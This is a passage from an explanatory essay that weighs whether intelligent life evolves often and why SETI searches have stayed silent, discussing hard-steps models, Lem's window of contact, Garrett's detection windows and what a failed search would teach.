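| Animals | Early animals quickly filled the available niches, or similar lineages died out |
| Humans | Other human species had similar intelligence and died out, perhaps because of us |

So a singularity may be an unlikely event, a likely one that prevented its own repetition, or the only one of several origins whose traces survive. None of these explanations is secure for all five steps. Booth and Doolittle, for instance, accept that other lineages may have come close to complex cells, but think it "ecologically naive" to suppose that our ancestors outcompeted them all.

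If the steps were not hard, something else has to explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues propose that conditions on Earth did not allow them to happen sooner. The atmosphere had no more than traces of oxygen for the first half of the Earth's history. People need a little over half of today's level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88% of it. Oxygen settled near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. Carter had assumed that the planet was suitable for us all along.

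The paper offers a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but doesn't claim to have refuted it. It also leaves open whether the rise of oxygen was likely. On a planet with different rocks or a different mass, oxygen might never build up, and the unlikely step would then be geological.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defends a revised version of Carter's model that takes these delays into account. If no further step was possible for 1.5 billion years while the planet changed, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. One of them is the emergence of humans, and Watson's best candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. But Watson accepts that one can also defend the view that there were no hard steps.

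Telescopes may help decide between them. Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres maintained by life, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen alone wouldn't be conclusive, because it can build up without life. Even if photosynthetic life were common in the Galaxy, there might be no other intelligent life to communicate with.

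The last 400 million years of the delay, which oxygen does not explain, matter most for Simpson's argument. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, so he counts whatever separates us from other animals as a hard step. A less drastic possibility is that such species appear every 400 million years on average. If conditions were right throughout, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years for the first would then be 37%, compared with about 1 in 3,000 if the average were 50 million years. So the record is good evidence against intelligence being quick and easy, but it does not show that a planet with a billion years available would usually fail to produce it.

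It also doesn't rule out that we were extremely lucky. In Carter's model, successful planets complete the hard steps at about the same time whether each step has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so we can't infer from the timing how close we are to case A.

### Clever animals without technology

The best evidence against case A comes from other animals. Mills and colleagues point out that crows use tools, that wolves and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, and that many species can solve puzzle boxes. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm with very little intelligence. Birds and mammals diverged more than 300 million years ago, and they build comparable sensory circuits from nerve cells that form in different places and at different times in the embryo. Complex cognition has therefore very probably evolved at least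 three times. Mayr credited birds with only the "rudiments" of intelligence and was doubtful about octopuses, but the evidence now counts against him on this point.

These origins are not completely independent, because all three groups inherited nerve cells from the same distant ancestors. Lineweaver thinks shared ancestry of this kind explains much apparent convergence. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* likewise argues that convergence becomes less likely the more distantly two species are related, because selection acts on different starting materials. Life on another planet would presumably share no ancestor with us. Octopuses are evidence that animals with nerve cells can become clever by very different routes, but not of how often life elsewhere evolves anything like a nerve cell.

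Lineweaver goes further and denies that "intelligent life" is a meaningful group. He says that a group broad enough to include aliens should also include our closest relatives on Earth, and since people exclude chimpanzees, they are talking about a single species. But groups defined by an ability don't have to follow family trees. Bats, birds and insects are all flying animals, although bats' closest relatives can't fly. Sagan likewise defined the beings he was looking for by their ability to build and operate radio telescopes.

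Every other animal falls far short of that standard. Octopuses live under water, where they can't make fire, and most die young without ever meeting their parents, so they have little chance to pass on what they learn. Crows make simple tools, but they have not built on them over many generations to reach anything like metalworking. Mills and colleagues say that nearly every ability behind human technology is found in some other animal, and that anthropologists struggle to name one that is unique to humans. But building a radio telescope requires many of these abilities in the same species, and humans are the only species known to have them all to a sufficient degree.

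Even humans were slow to develop the technology to send signals into space. Mayr counted at least 20 human civilisations, only one of which did so. Sagan replied that the Aztecs might also have built radio telescopes, in centuries or millennia, if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. We can't say whether crows or octopuses would ever have developed such technology without us, but they had not done so in the millions of years before humans appeared.

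## Could intelligent species be common and still go undetected?

The main text of Ćirković's paper does not mention the Fermi paradox, but his two cases have different implications for it. In case A, where evolution almost never produces intelligence, there is no paradox, because there is nobody for us to detect. In case B, where intelligence evolves often, SETI has plenty to look for, but we have to explain why we haven't found any of it.

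*Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) cites estimates that one species would need between 1 million and 100 million years to colonise the Galaxy. It also cites Lineweaver's calculation that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth. If intelligence usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, a species from such a planet could have colonised the Galaxy 19 times over, even at the slowest estimate. The paradox would remain even if no species travelled between stars, because we haven't seen any distant technology either. *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (Cirkovic, 2016) points out that any civilisation we do detect should be older than ours, because even slightly younger ones would not yet be detectable.

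In the 2009 paper, Ćirković classes "rare Earth" solutions, which would include case A, as a rejection of Copernicanism. This is awkward for Simpson's contingency argument, which starts from the Copernican premise that the human body is not special among possible bodies and concludes that the Earth is very special among planets. Copernicanism can't be used to choose between the two cases, because it supports case A when applied to bodies and case B when applied to planets.

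Ćirković also objected directly to case A. If someone puts the chance of intelligence at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and still calls our existence a happy accident, a creationist can reply that a miracle is more likely. But this objection works only if there are too few planets for such an accident to be likely. If the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, even an event this improbable may happen somewhere, and observers will exist only where it does.

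Case B may be compatible with silence if catastrophes keep setting life back. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, divided the habitable part of the Galaxy into a grid of cells, each with no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilisation. A cell could change state every million years, at rates based partly on the Earth's history. Civilisations could spread to neighbouring cells, and supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could destroy life. Civilisations occupied only a small fraction of the region at the end, averaged over ten runs. However, one input was a guess that a civilisation typically lasts about 20 million years.

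### Could intelligence be a passing phase?

In 1964, Simpson worried that we might use our intelligence to wipe ourselves out, in which case it would have been adaptive only briefly, though he did not expect this to happen. Ćirković thinks we have more to worry about today, adding global warming and the misuse of biotechnology to nuclear war. If one of them destroyed us, he says, an impartial observer would have to count our kind of intelligence as maladaptive. He therefore associates optimism about our future with case B, and pessimism with Simpson's conclusion.

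But self-destruction affects how long intelligence lasts, not how often it arises. Natural selection can't foresee a nuclear war 100,000 years ahead, so the danger does nothing to stop intelligence from evolving. Every intelligent species in the Galaxy could destroy itself within a few centuries and case B could still be true. We would seldom find anyone, because:

average number of species at one time = new species per year × years each one lasts

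Self-destruction is also a weak explanation for the silence of a whole Galaxy, as Ćirković argued in 2009. A nuclear war can explain why one civilisation is silent, but explaining the silence of the whole Galaxy this way would require many unconnected civilisations to make the same fatal mistake. He prefers explanations in which a single cause affects many planets at once, as a gamma-ray burst might.

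In Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence*, intelligence disappears without any great disaster. In his essay on the novel, Ćirković explains that Schroeder treats intelligence as an adaptation like any other, which lasts only while it is useful. Humans could move into a swamp and push out the crocodiles, but they would need machines and a society to maintain them. Over millions of years, some war or breakdown would end that society, and the crocodiles would return because they only need to swim and eat. A species that fully mastered its technology might even stop thinking about it, much as we throw stones without thinking about ballistics.

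Ćirković doubts that civilisations have to die out. A civilisation could build layers of safeguards, each ready to take over when another fails, and he sees no clear reason why it could not keep adding to them. In 2009 he also objected that even if all the old civilisations are extinct, we should still see the large structures they built.

### The window of contact

Ćirković's stronger version of the case against SETI comes from *Fiasco*, Lem's last novel. Lem describes a "window of contact" that opens when a species has advanced technology and closes when it begins to alter its own natural intelligence (in our case, the brain). The window is short because technological progress accelerates. Lem estimates that people took 16,000 years to get from the torch to the oil lamp, but only a hundred to get from the lamp to the laser. A species lacks the technology to communicate before the window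 opens, and after it closes, the species either isolates itself or communicates with its equals by means we can't detect.

Ćirković turns this into the Fiasco argument. It starts from nearly the same two lines as Simpson's contingency argument, that humans exist and that they fill a negligible part of morphospace, and it reaches the same conclusion, that we have a negligible chance of detecting another intelligent species in the Galaxy. Only lines 3 and 4 are new. In paraphrase:

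3. Intelligent species pass through the part of morphospace where we could detect them, the window of contact, at a rate proportional to its size.
4. That part is not much larger than the part that humans fill.

Ćirković prefers Lem's version to Simpson's mainly because it allows for what happens after a species becomes intelligent. Simpson asked only whether intelligence arises. In Lem's version, species enter the window in which we could detect them, keep evolving and then leave it, so the Galaxy could be full of intelligent species and still seem empty to us. The argument doesn't depend on pessimism about our own future, since a species can leave the window without dying out. It also doesn't require a definition of intelligence, because all that matters is whether we could detect the species.

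The formal version is weaker than the idea behind it. Line 4 repeats the mistake in line 4 of Simpson's argument. Card's insect-like Formics would be in the window if they had radio and had not modified their brains, and so would many other creatures that look nothing like us. There is no reason to think they all fit into a region of morphospace not much larger than ours. Line 3 also wrongly treats volume as a measure of probability.

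The argument that intelligent species could be common yet undetected works better without morphospace, the space of possible biological forms. Suppose that a new technological species arises in the Galaxy every 100,000 years on average, and that we could detect each one for 1,000 years. Over 10 billion years, the Galaxy would produce 100,000 of these species, but the average number detectable at any one time would be 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01. If we looked at a random time, there would be about a 99% chance that none were detectable.

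Carl Sagan had suggested something similar in 1973, when he argued that we might be unable to detect a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has since tied the length of the window to the pace of technology. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that technology grows exponentially, and that we can detect a civilisation from the time its technology becomes noticeable until it is a million times more advanced. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so:

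window ≈ 20 × the time technology takes to double

The last column of this table applies his windows to the example of one new species every 100,000 years.

| Doubling time | Window | Average number detectable at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 2,000 years | 0.02 |
| 25 years (late 20th century) | 500 years | 0.005 |
| 5 years (early AI era) | 100 years | 0.001 |
| 1 year (self-improving machines) | 20 years | 0.0002 |

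Garrett considers a much higher birth rate, about one detectable civilisation per century, which he calls optimistic. Even at that rate, if each civilisation were detectable for 20 years, an average of only 0.2 would be detectable at any time.

The factor of a million is a guess, but raising it to 10¹⁵ makes the window only two and a half times as long. The important assumption is that there is an upper limit at all. Garrett's evidence for a limit is that within 50 years the Earth has gone from a few powerful broadcasting stations to billions of weak digital devices, which the usual searches would miss. But we have not gone silent, and Garrett also cites simulations in which a sufficiently advanced receiver could pick up our phones and radars together.

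Some civilisations in Lem's novel decide never to redesign themselves. By his definition they never leave the window, yet he also takes it as obvious that they would be silent. If 1% of species made this choice and each stayed detectable for 10 million years, the average number detectable at one time in the example would rise from 0.01 to about 1.

In his exchange with Carl Sagan, Ernst Mayr told a fable about a similar window for contact. Aliens send signals to Earth for a billion years and get no reply. In 1800 they decide to try for one more century, and in 1900 they conclude that Earth has no intelligent life. Mayr concluded that even thousands of civilisations would be very unlikely to make contact, because each can answer for such a short time. But his aliens transmit for a billion years, so anyone looking for them would have that long to find them.

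### Traces that outlast their makers

We may be able to detect a species without communicating with it. Ćirković points out that ants can find our picnics even though they can't talk to us. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that surround their star with structures to capture its light. The structures would give off waste heat, which infrared telescopes could detect whether or not the builders wanted to communicate.

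Ćirković uses this point against Simpson, who had considered only beings able to communicate with us, and offers it as a first reason to favour case B. The point doesn't strictly support that case, since it doesn't make intelligence evolve more often, but it does mean that SETI can find species that Simpson's verdict doesn't cover.

The point weakens the Fiasco argument more, though Ćirković doesn't apply it there. If one new species still appears every 100,000 years, and 1% of them leave traces that last 100 million years, the Galaxy gains a new set of traces every 10 million years. About 10 sets then exist at any one time, a thousand times the average number of species in the window. Even if only one species in a thousand left such traces, there would be one set on average. So the argument requires nearly every species to fall silent and leave nothing we could see.

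Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, accepts that beacons and giant structures may outlive the civilisations that built them. He recommends searching for waste heat because any technology that uses energy on a large scale must produce it. But nobody knows whether anyone builds such structures or whether they would survive for 100 million years.

A defender of the Fiasco argument needs a reason for silence that applies to almost every civilisation. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury suggested one in 2006, and Ćirković summarises it in his 2009 paper. Computers can run more efficiently in colder surroundings, so advanced civilisations may move to the cold outer edge of the Galaxy and stay compact instead of building empires. If efficiency matters to all of them, they could all become hard to see without agreeing to hide. This explanation is more plausible than thousands of separate nuclear wars,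 but in the example even one exception in a thousand would leave something for us to find.

### What would silence tell us?

Ćirković thinks we would learn something about contingency and convergence even from a failed search. Mayr, who expected a negative result, told Sagan that it "will not tell us anything" about whether there is intelligence elsewhere. Which of them is right depends on how likely the search was to succeed if case B is true.

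Suppose we start with even odds on cases A and B, and a search finds nothing. In case A we would have expected this. If *s* is the chance that the search would have succeeded in case B, then by Bayes' theorem:

P(case B after silence) = (1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*)

If the search had only a 1% chance of success, silence lowers the probability of case B from 50% to 49.7%, and Mayr is right for practical purposes. We have learned a great deal if the search had a 90% chance, because silence then lowers the probability to 9%.

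The searches so far are probably much closer to the first situation. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 searches in 65 years and says they have covered "only a minute fraction" of the possibilities. A signal could come from any direction, at any time and frequency, and in many forms. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), astronomers have concentrated on radio and on narrowband signals. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues compared the radio searches up to then to checking one hot tub of water from all the Earth's oceans. Breakthrough Listen, a large search that began in 2016, has covered more than all the earlier ones combined, but even a thousand times as much searching as Wright's group counted would be like checking only a few Olympic swimming pools of water.

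A search's chance of success depends on how common its target is, as well as on the fraction searched. We could learn quite a lot about plankton from a hot tub of seawater, but almost nothing about whales. Similarly, the searches so far can set limits on how many strong signals there are of the kinds they looked for, but they can't rule out a few civilisations, or quiet ones.

We may have missed signals that reached us, but this gives only limited reason to hope that we will detect one. Grimaldi calculated how many signals we must have missed since 1960 for there to be a 95% chance of a detectable signal today from within a few hundred light-years. The number is implausibly large and can exceed the number of habitable planets in that range. He concludes that the best prospects are several thousand light-years away, and that even there we should expect only a few signals.

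Ćirković claims both that the Fiasco argument is strong and that we would learn about contingency from a failed search. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the stronger the Fiasco argument is, the less we can learn about evolution from not hearing anyone. In the example with a 1,000-year window, the Galaxy has produced 100,000 technological species, but by Grimaldi's method the chance that any species' signals crossed the Earth at some point in the past 65 years is about 1.1%. Even a perfect search for them would almost certainly have failed.

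A search for long-lasting traces would be more informative, but only up to a point. Suppose that in case B there is a 50% chance that some species has left traces we could see. If a perfect search found none, the probability of case B would fall from 50% to 33%. It could not fall further, because intelligence might still be common without leaving such traces.

The case for continuing to search therefore rests mostly on its low cost and how much we would learn from a detection. Ćirković says that both supporters and sceptics rank SETI among the cheapest empirical sciences, so Simpson's complaint about billions spent on space hardly applies to it. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) contrasts SETI with Mars Sample Return and the Habitable Worlds Observatory, two missions meant to look for signs of any kind of life, which cost about $10 billion each. It adds that radio searches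 can reach more than a billion times as many targets. That advantage disappears if planets with life outnumber planets with detectable transmitters by a billion to one, which they might if life is common and transmitters are detectable only for a short time. Searches for traces of technology avoid part of this problem. They can also be cheap, since astronomers can look for waste heat and oddly dimming stars in surveys made for other reasons.
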